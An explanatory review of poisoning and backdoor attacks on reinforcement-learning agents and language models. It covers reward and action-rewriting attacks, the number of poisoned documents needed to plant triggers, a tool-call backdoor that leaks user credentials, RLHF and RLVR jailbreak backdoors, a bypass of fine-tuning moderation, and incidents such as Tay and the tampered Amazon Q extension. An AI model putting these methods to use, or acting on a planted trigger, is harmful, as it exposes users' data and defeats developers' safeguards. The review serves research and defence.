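| Q*bert | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |

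Success is the probability that the victim takes the target action when it sees the trigger. Normal performance is the victim's reward without the trigger, as a share of what an unpoisoned agent gets. SleeperNets stopped tampering whenever its success reached 100 per cent, which cut the share of poisoned steps to one in 100,000 on Breakout.

### When the rewards have to look normal

SleeperNets can require enormous changes to rewards. Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range, which erases these changes, and a simple check for impossible values would detect them. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) therefore requires every false reward to stay within the range of the true ones.

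They give an example in which one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good action is worth 99. An attacker limited to rewards between 0 and 1 can offer at most 1 for the target action. Forcing the victim to take the target action during training doesn't help, because the victim still sees the episode end.

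The Q-Incept attack rewrites the record of what the victim did. Suppose the river robot crosses the bridge and reaches the depot. The attacker edits the record so that the robot appears to have seen the trigger and waited. After enough of these edits, the robot learns that waiting gets it across whenever the trigger is present. To choose which steps to edit, the attacker trains its own DQN on the victim's experience and looks for actions that turned out unusually well or badly.

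| Environment | Victim's training steps | Share poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 15 million | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 10 million | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 40 million | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 15 million | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2, network defence | 5 million | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
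| Highway Merge | 100,000 | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 3 million | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

The last three columns give success rates under the limit on rewards. When the attack did not rewrite actions, success on CAGE-2 fell below 5 per cent. In a test on Q*bert, poisoning 0.5 per cent of a DQN victim's steps did not noticeably reduce its normal performance. It scored 14,092 with poisoning and 13,724 without, a difference well within the variation between runs, and the backdoor worked 92.6 per cent of the time.

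### Backdoors that need less access

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents Daze, a backdoor attack that works through a malicious simulator and needs no access to the rewards, but has to tamper more often than earlier attacks. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) moves the attack to a compromised component of the training software or to the finished network. An attacker that edits the finished network doesn't have to influence how the victim learns.

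For victims that learn from a fixed dataset, *CS-GBA* (2026) chooses the most influential samples to tamper with. This lets it limit the attack to 5 per cent of the data, half the budget of the earlier attack it uses for comparison.

The trigger can also be hard to design. *TooBadRL* (2025) treats three choices as decisive for the attack: when to insert the trigger, which part of the observation to change, and by how much. On physical robots, a printed pattern also doesn't look the same on camera each time. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses a generative model to produce varied printable triggers, and its attack outperformed earlier ones on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

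### Does a complex environment protect the victim?

These experiments give little support to the idea, which Hang Xu's claim might suggest, that victims in complex environments are safer from an attacker that can edit training data. Pacman, with image observations and 40 million training steps, was fully vulnerable to Q-Incept, while Highway Merge, a short driving task, was the least vulnerable.

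Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons for that resistance. Rewards in Highway Merge are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the victim for disobeying. A crash ends the episode at once, so a bad target action can lose the victim a lot of reward. The victim also learns too quickly for the attacker's DQN to keep up. When they gave the attacker a fully trained DQN from the start, success rose from 61.6 to 93.4 per cent. In this case the attacker's learning was the bottleneck, because the task was quick to learn rather than complex.

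Longer training also gives the attacker more opportunities. Ten per cent of Highway Merge's training is 10,000 steps, while 0.3 per cent of Pacman's is 120,000, so an attacker can tamper with many steps while altering only a small share of a long run. A demanding task can also be easier to sabotage. For example, a maze with more crossroads offers more chances to block the only route.

CAGE-2 fits the claim better. The researchers suspect it was hard to poison partly because the victim has many actions to choose from. Even so, poisoning 1.5 per cent of steps instead of 1 per cent raised the success rate to 100 per cent.

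Complexity still matters when an attacker wants an elaborate behaviour, because the attacker has to obtain a policy for that behaviour. It also matters when the attacker can't reach the rewards or the training records, so Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the systems on which agents train.

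## Poisoning experiments on language models

A language model learns largely by imitation, training on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. An attacker that wants a certain behaviour can write examples of it, or have another model write them, and mix them into the training data. This avoids much of the work described so far, because the attacker doesn't need to work out which rewards or terrain would lead the victim to that behaviour. There may therefore be no attack strategy to learn.

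A large action space doesn't by itself make attacks hard. The action space is largest in this setting, because the attacker can write any text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹⁰⁰ possible documents of 1,680 tokens, a typical length for the poisoned documents in the experiment described next, compared with 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of heights for the 10 by 10 terrain grid. But the attacker doesn't have to search all the possible texts, because a great many of them show the behaviour it wants.

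Researchers therefore usually measure difficulty by how many poisoned examples it takes to change the victim's behaviour. This measures how hard the victim is to teach, whereas Xu's claim is about how hard a strategy is to find.

Poison can enter a language model's training at several stages. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers based on human judgements or automatic checks.

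### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need more poison samples as models and their training data grow. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data.

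The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times. The target behaviour was a simple backdoor in which the model produces gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. Text was already visibly damaged at a rise of 50.

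The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, a 0.1 per cent share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

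Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because it almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Similarly, the river robot's estimate for the bridge doesn't change while it takes the road. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, when they continued the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch languages more than 80 per cent of the time after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to the curve they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples required by only about five.

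The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the victim trains. At the highest learning rate tested for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 were enough, while a rate one sixteenth as high required 90. An attacker who slips documents into somebody else's training data doesn't control the learning rate, so the figure of 250, found for one behaviour under one training procedure, may not carry over to others.

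Installing a backdoor is also easier than making it last. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Fine-tuning on examples of the opposite behaviour, answering German questions in English, weakened it much faster. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and more of this training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

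Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. In its summary of the study, Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to make models write flawed code or bypass their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training data. Developers filter the data they collect, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) argues that a small number of documents could be effective if they survive this filtering.

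### Do complex behaviours need more poison?

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the numbers of poisoned and clean examples affect the learning of a more complex behaviour. The victim was an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The poisoning was meant to make it respond to a cue by doing what the user asked and also making a hidden call that leaked the user's credentials. The researchers varied both numbers separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model.

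No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed is several times higher than for backdoors that make the model produce gibberish or change language. Chance also affected the results near the threshold. Four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost the same training loss ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

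Clean examples helped the attacker in these runs by teaching the agent when to behave normally. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated on ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this effect. A small set of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on its own could create a reliable one once the researchers added clean examples of the same task in the same format. The model learned from the clean examples that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones.

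The higher count may not be due to the behaviour's complexity, because Pallakonda and colleagues used different models and training settings from Souly and colleagues. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, changing only the learning rate raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) isolates complexity better, although it varies the trigger instead of the behaviour. The backdoor should activate only if the input contains every string in a set of one to ten strings. With nine strings, some of the five training runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. One likely reason is that the model has to ignore every incomplete combination of the strings, and ten strings have 1,023 of these, counting the case where none appears.

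Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared three behaviours using datasets of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a strong political bias. Another behaviour was a backdoor that would make a model write vulnerable code only when the prompt gave a certain year. GPT-4o mini learned this to a moderate degree, but most of the GPT models did not learn it. The bias required no trigger, so the models had less to learn. The backdoor might also have worked with more poisoned examples, since Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for theirs.

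In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of a fixed amount of poison. They trained 22 models on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one set of tests, they poisoned 5 per cent of the pairs to make a model worse in one respect whenever a trigger appeared. A separate model scored the answers. Averaged over the 22 models, the score for the targeted quality fell by 43 points for helpfulness, 37 for instruction-following, 12 for truthfulness and 5 for honesty.

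The poison consisted of swapped labels on existing pairs of answers. Two answers may differ less in honesty than in helpfulness, which would leave the victim less to learn from when the target behaviour is dishonesty. The results shouldn't be read as a ranking by complexity, because becoming dishonest isn't obviously more complicated than becoming unhelpful.

In their other tests, results varied widely even though complexity stayed the same. The target behaviour was to mention a particular name or topic, and the researchers poisoned 3 per cent of the data. Llama-2 7B mentioned Donald Trump 96 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but Tesla only 4 points more often. Llama-3 8B mentioned Tesla 6 points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question, and 94 points more often when it was a phrase that didn't fit the conversation. A model presumably learns an unusual trigger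 more easily because it stands out from the clean data.

Overall, complex behaviours seem to require more poison, as Xu's third factor would suggest if it applied to the victim's learning. But the amount needed varies at least as much with other choices, such as the trigger.

### Poisoned feedback

An attacker has less control when the victim learns from rewards instead of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the model to comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger.

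The reward model was easy to corrupt. Normally it preferred the safer answer about 73 per cent of the time. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or 212 conversations, reduced this to about 42 per cent when the trigger was present. Corrupting the final language model required poisoning about 5 per cent of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations.

This is partly because the annotator can't choose the answers the language model trains on. The model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. This resembles the exploration problem in reward poisoning. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates mislabelled data because honest annotators often disagree.

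Two of their variations bear on Xu's claim. When the backdoor only had to work for one harmful topic, poisoning 3 per cent of the data was enough, so the broader behaviour needed more poison under the same training method. Against the reward model, poisoning only the most harmful conversations worked about as well as picking conversations at random, so a cleverer search would have helped little in that part of the attack.

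Unlike Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Running the reinforcement learning stage a second time over data with 3 per cent poison made the attack work, but less well than a single pass at 5 per cent, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. However, the second pass only repeated the same prompts, which may have less effect than new ones. A better test would add clean data while keeping the number of poisoned conversations fixed.

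*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives some theoretical support to the view that feedback is hard to poison. A preference is a choice between two answers, and its effect on the learned policy is less direct and harder to predict than that of a numerical score. The paper cites an analysis showing that an attacker who can only add preferences may need to add many.

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judgements with automatic checks of the answer. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that this makes training essentially immune to poisoned preferences, because it has no outside preference labels to corrupt. But an attacker may still be able to add problems to the training set. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the prompts, without changing the checker, so that the victim model lost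 its reward if it refused a harmful request.

Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned prompts in training sets of between 8,000 and 13,000 problems. After training on mathematics, Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 76 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger, compared with 9 per cent before training. The rates for the four other models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, ranged from 60 to 75 per cent across mathematics, science and programming. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as models trained on clean data. Guo and colleagues write that 200 prompts are enough regardless of the size of the dataset. Training on the poisoned prompts alone gave nearly the same success rates, which supports their claim, but the three training sets were similar in size.

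The attack works because safety training makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them, and reinforcement learning makes any rewarded answer more likely. An attacker on the chain had to lead its victim to the wall step by step. A pretrained language model already has a huge range of behaviours, so the attacker here only has to reward one that the victim sometimes shows.

| Stage and study | Target behaviour | Poison that worked |
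|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents; 100 failed |
| Fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | 50 to 90 examples |
| Fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden tool call | Usually 1,000 examples or more; under 750 failed |
| Human feedback, Rando and Tramèr | Complying with requests on one harmful topic | 3%, about 1,300 conversations |
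| Human feedback, Rando and Tramèr | Complying with any harmful request | 5%, about 2,100 conversations |
| Automatic checks, Guo and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | 200 prompts |

The table gives two figures for the number of examples used to make a model comply with harmful requests, 200 and about 2,100. The models and datasets differ, but the gap suggests that the attacker's point of access can matter at least as much as the complexity of the behaviour.

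Attackers may also reach an agent's training data through the material the agent works with. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called environment poisoning. It targets developers who record a teacher agent at work to train a student model. The attacker plants instructions where the teacher will read them, the teacher follows them, and the student learns the corrupted behaviour. Xu's method shares the name but requires the attacker to find an environment in which the target behaviour is the best policy, whereas here the attacker only has to get the teacher to obey a piece of text.

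### Are larger models harder to poison?

A model's size does not reliably protect it from poisoning, and several studies found that larger models are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused a 3-billion-parameter model to misclassify texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected in a second test from the same paper, which was meant to damage the models' general performance.

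Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models learn more from poisoned data, using 24 models of between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned significantly more harmful compliance and political bias from the same data. They also tended to learn more of the code backdoor, but that trend could have been chance (p = 0.13). In one series, Gemma 2, larger models learned less from the poisoned data. The code trend is also significant when Gemma 2 is excluded, but that result is less convincing because it leaves out the only series with the opposite trend.

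Other results on model size are mixed. When Fu and colleagues tried to make models mention particular names and topics, the average increase was 31 points for Qwen-2.5 7B and 78 for the 14B version. For Llama-2 it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and only 12 at 13 billion. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between those two Llama-2 sizes. In Guo and colleagues' mathematics tests, success fell as Qwen-2.5 grew, from 74 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 64 per cent at 14 billion.

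Some of this disagreement probably arises because the models being compared differ in other ways besides size, such as training data and safety training. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models in the same way, and found that size made almost no difference to the number of poisoned documents required. A larger model still gives attackers more opportunities, because its developer has to collect more text.

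### Language models that design the poison

Attackers in these experiments rarely have to search for long. Bowen and colleagues found a way around the moderation system that was supposed to stop customers from fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful data. One of them came up with the idea in a morning, and implementing it took an afternoon. Poisoning 2 per cent of the data reduced the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o refused from 94 to 4 per cent.

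Language models can do much of the remaining work. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite ordinary answers so that they mentioned the chosen name. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) automates the whole design. Its agents, which are built on language models, choose a trigger to suit the context, write the poisoned responses and revise their work. The resulting poison was effective across a range of tasks and victim models.

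Guo and colleagues came closer to the practice on proxy agents that Xu described. They didn't assume access to the victim, so they tested candidate prompts on several Llama-3 models and kept the 200 that seemed most useful for training. The selected prompts also worked on Qwen and Mistral models. This kind of practice takes little compute because the proxies only have to answer the prompts, whereas Xu's attacker had to wait for its proxy to train after every change.

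A pretrained attacker therefore seems to avoid much of the learning that an attacker starting from scratch has to do. TD3 began with random changes to the rewards and never taught a complete target policy, while a language model starts with good prior knowledge, from pretraining, of what a trigger, a plausible answer or a tool call looks like.

It is less clear how far this advantage extends to the problems that TD3 failed to solve. Language models are good at writing examples of a behaviour, but reshaping terrain so that a nine-move detour becomes the best route requires predicting how a particular learner will respond. None of these studies gave a pretrained model that task. An attacker with a good first guess would need fewer attempts than one that starts at random, but each attempt would take just as long, because the attacker would still have to train a proxy to check each guess.

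## Poisoning outside the laboratory

Few cases of poisoning against deployed systems have been documented, and in all of them the attackers seem to have followed simple rules. No published account describes an attacker that trained its strategy on a proxy. This could be because such strategies are hard to learn, as Xu claims, but attackers may also have had no reason to try.

### The Tay chatbot

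In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and two messaging services. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Tay repeated whatever users wrote after the phrase "repeat after me". Other users got it to agree with hateful statements.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). It blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, didn't explain what the vulnerability was. This leaves some doubt about whether the attack was poisoning, because a chatbot that repeats a sentence on command hasn't necessarily learned anything. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US research organisation, treats it as poisoning. According to the catalogue, users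 of the 4chan forum filled Tay's training data with offensive language, and Tay then used it unprompted with other people. Zhang and colleagues also cite Tay as a real example in their paper on reward poisoning, although none of the other accounts mentions rewards.

The attackers could change only what they wrote to Tay. They probably used some trial and error, since Tay answered at once and everyone on Twitter could see which messages worked. But they needed no proxy, and the attack took less than a day.

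### Spam filters and malware detectors

The best evidence of large-scale poisoning comes from webmail. Providers let users vote on whether a message is spam, and the filters learn from these votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) showed that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had taken over, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. In four months of data from a large provider, the paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

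These spammers had an enormous action space, because a million accounts with two possible votes each allow 2 to the power of a million combinations for a single message. But a spammer doesn't have to search them, since the best vote from every account is "not spam", so the hard part is taking over the accounts.

Spammers can also try to mislead a filter by adding innocent words to their messages. This might confuse a Bayesian filter, which learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) found that opinions on whether this works depended on what people were selling. Two companies with other kinds of filter claimed that it did, while makers of Bayesian filters denied it. The article also describes two earlier attacks on a Bayesian filter called POPFile. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical. In this case,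 a lack of information about the victim does seem to make poisoning harder, because the most useful words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person and spammers can't know them.

Spammers seem to have ignored another attack, even though it was easy to carry out. The attacker sends spam that contains huge numbers of dictionary words, and a filter that trains on this spam starts to block legitimate mail. Mason (2008) discussed the attack in *interesting paper*, a message to a mailing list for users and developers of the SpamBayes filter. Researchers had shown that an attacker could make SpamBayes useless by controlling 1 per cent of its training messages. Mason noted that somebody had published a very similar attack in 2004, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it. Spammers only had to follow a fixed rule, so they probably ignored the attack because they want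 people to receive their messages and gain little from blocking other people's mail.

Malware detectors are trained partly on files that people share. In 2020, according to MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples of one ransomware family on VirusTotal, a popular site for sharing suspicious files. An unknown attacker had used a public tool called metame to turn one file into many variants. Several security companies began to classify the variants as ransomware, even though most of them didn't run, and MITRE concludes that they poisoned the data used to train detectors. MITRE's step-by-step account includes no test of the variants against a detector, so there is no sign that the attacker learned a strategy.

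### Recommendations and search rankings

Recommender systems often use clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so anyone who can fake these can tamper with the rewards. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) describes how people have gamed search rankings and posted fake reviews to promote or smear products. Such manipulation is well established, but it isn't always poisoning, because a fake review can mislead readers or raise an average score without changing what a model has learned. The attacker also knows in advance to praise its own product and criticise its rivals'.

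### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

The 26 newest case studies in the July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue comprise seven incidents and 19 exercises by researchers, and none describes poisoned training data. In two of the incidents, the attackers tampered with the software around a model instead:

- In July 2025, somebody added instructions to Amazon's Q coding extension that told its AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.
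- In September 2025, somebody impersonating the email company Postmark offered a tool that let AI agents send emails. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker changed it to send them a copy of every email.

There are also open campaigns to poison AI systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages, so that AI companies collect it as training data. It was unclear how many owners would take part and whether the companies could easily filter the code out. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but it may have drawn on search results, in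 which case no model had to train on the story. Both campaigns spread bad material widely, but neither report describes them adjusting it to how a model responds.

Attackers can also get an agent to store instructions in its memory, which changes its later behaviour without any training, as MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes. A third-party guide called *MITRE ATLAS* states that Microsoft confirmed real attacks of this kind in February 2026.

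In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Microsoft published this as threat research.

### Which threats organisations consider realistic

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). When NIST published an earlier edition of this classification, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence. However, this does not show that poisoning is common.

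MITRE's ratings are more informative because they separate research from real incidents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The 2026 catalogue gives these ratings:

| Technique | Rating |
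|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | Realized |
| Hiding malware in a model file | Realized |
| Poisoning a model, for example by editing its weights | Demonstrated |
| Developing new adversarial attacks, including ones made for a particular victim | Demonstrated |

A learned poisoning strategy would belong in both the first and last rows, and MITRE doesn't rate the last row as "Realized". MITRE's description of data poisoning covers data, labels, feedback and data collection, but doesn't mention changes to an agent's training environment, such as those Xu's attacker makes.

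A single incident is enough for a technique to count as "Realized". PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, which reproduces MITRE's entry, lists only two incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, and an exercise involving datasets that consist of web addresses. In that exercise, researchers found that an attacker could poison ten popular datasets by buying expired domains and replacing their contents, which requires no learned strategy.

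Surveys provide little evidence about poisoning outside the laboratory. Cisco cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66 per cent of organisations expected AI to have the biggest effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37 per cent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Neither figure is specific to poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* checked surveys and analyst reports and found no figure for how often poisoning happens.

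On its website Securelist, the security company Kaspersky considers poisoning far more dangerous to one of its anti-spam models than misleading inputs, because outsiders can't interact with the model directly. But this isolation would also make it harder for an attacker to learn a poisoning strategy, since the attacker couldn't easily see how the model responded.

### What a learned attack would need

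An attacker using Xu's method needs a setting of the training environment that it can change. Xu and colleagues argue that third parties can easily reach such settings, and give gravity and surface friction as examples. An outsider might be able to make a warehouse floor slippery, but could not change gravity.

The attacker also needs an accurate proxy for the victim's environment. In the grid experiments, it trained in the same terrain as its victim. To attack a warehouse robot, it would need a simulator that responds to a slippery floor as the real warehouse does. The robot's developer may have one, but an attacker that can break into the developer's computers to steal it may also be able to alter the training data or the robot's policy directly.

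Then the attacker has to practise. On the grid of 36 cells, this took 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours) on a professional graphics card. If that run included 300 to 800 practice attacks, like the two runs for which Xu and colleagues give numbers, each attack took about 100 to 280 seconds. If the victim needed a day of training per practice attack, 300 attacks run one after another would take 300 days.

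This is only an illustration, because the 23 hours can't simply be scaled up to a larger system. The total time depends on how many practice attacks the attacker needs and how long each one takes, and neither depends on size alone. For example, an attacker on a grid of just 16 cells still failed at the long detour after about 20,000 practice attacks. The time per practice attack depends on the victim's algorithm and how many copies the attacker can run at once. It also includes training the attacker's own networks, which may take a smaller share of the time when the victim is larger.

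Finally, the changes have to go unnoticed. Even the least conspicuous attack on the grid changed the terrain by about 40 per cent, and people would probably notice if a warehouse changed that much. Xu and colleagues assumed that the victim was unaware of the attack and kept training normally after each change, although they mention learning methods that can identify changes to an environment.

The webmail spammers had few of these problems. Anyone with an account can vote, and the spammers didn't need a proxy or any practice. Each of their votes looked like one an honest user might cast.

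### Why there are so few recorded cases

The difficulty of learning a strategy can explain the lack of learned attacks, but not why simple poisoning is also rarely documented. The dictionary attack on spam filters was public and easy to carry out, but Mason still hadn't seen anyone use it.

There is more direct evidence that attackers have easier options. The Amazon and Postmark incidents required no knowledge of how a model learns. Trend Micro, another security company, found 1,453 AI models in exposed container registries, which are online storage for packaged software. An attacker who can write to such a registry can replace a model with one the attacker has trained.

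Another possible reason is that few deployed systems learn continually from outsiders. Tay and the webmail filters, the two clearest examples of systems that did, both attracted attackers, Tay within a day. Many language models instead learn from data that their developers collect and filter before training. An attacker can put text on the web but may have to wait months to see whether it had any effect, which is too slow for learning by trial and error on the victim itself.

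Poisoning may also go undetected. The VirusTotal attacker carelessly uploaded many variants within a short time, all with the same compile time. A more careful attacker might have escaped notice, and a backdoor can stay hidden until somebody uses its trigger. MITRE also relies partly on users to submit cases, so its catalogue is incomplete. But undetected attacks could also be simple, so even a large number of them wouldn't show that attackers had learned their strategies.

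Several of these explanations could be true at once. Different observations would support each of them:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Strategies are too hard to learn | Investigators find simulators and abandoned attempts on attackers' computers |
| Simpler attacks are enough | Attackers with access to training data ignore it and steal or replace the model; they turn to learned poisoning once developers block easier routes |
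| Few systems learn from outsiders | Poisoning is common among the systems that do, and starts soon after a product begins to learn from its users |
| Poisoning goes undetected | Defenders miss most of the poison that testers secretly plant; audits of old datasets uncover past attacks |

Secretly planting poison would also let us roughly estimate how many attacks go unrecorded. If defenders found one in ten planted attacks, the two incidents listed under training data poisoning would suggest about 20 attacks in total. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to find as planted ones and that defenders report every attack they find.

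Voting records from webmail could help show whether any spammers had learned a strategy. A spammer with a fixed rule votes "not spam" on its own messages whatever the filter does. A spammer with a learned, adaptive strategy would change its voting after the filter updates, and might cast some votes that seem to work against its own interests, much as the attacker on the chain first had to lead its victim away from the goal. Ramachandran and colleagues had four months of votes, which might be enough to look for this pattern.
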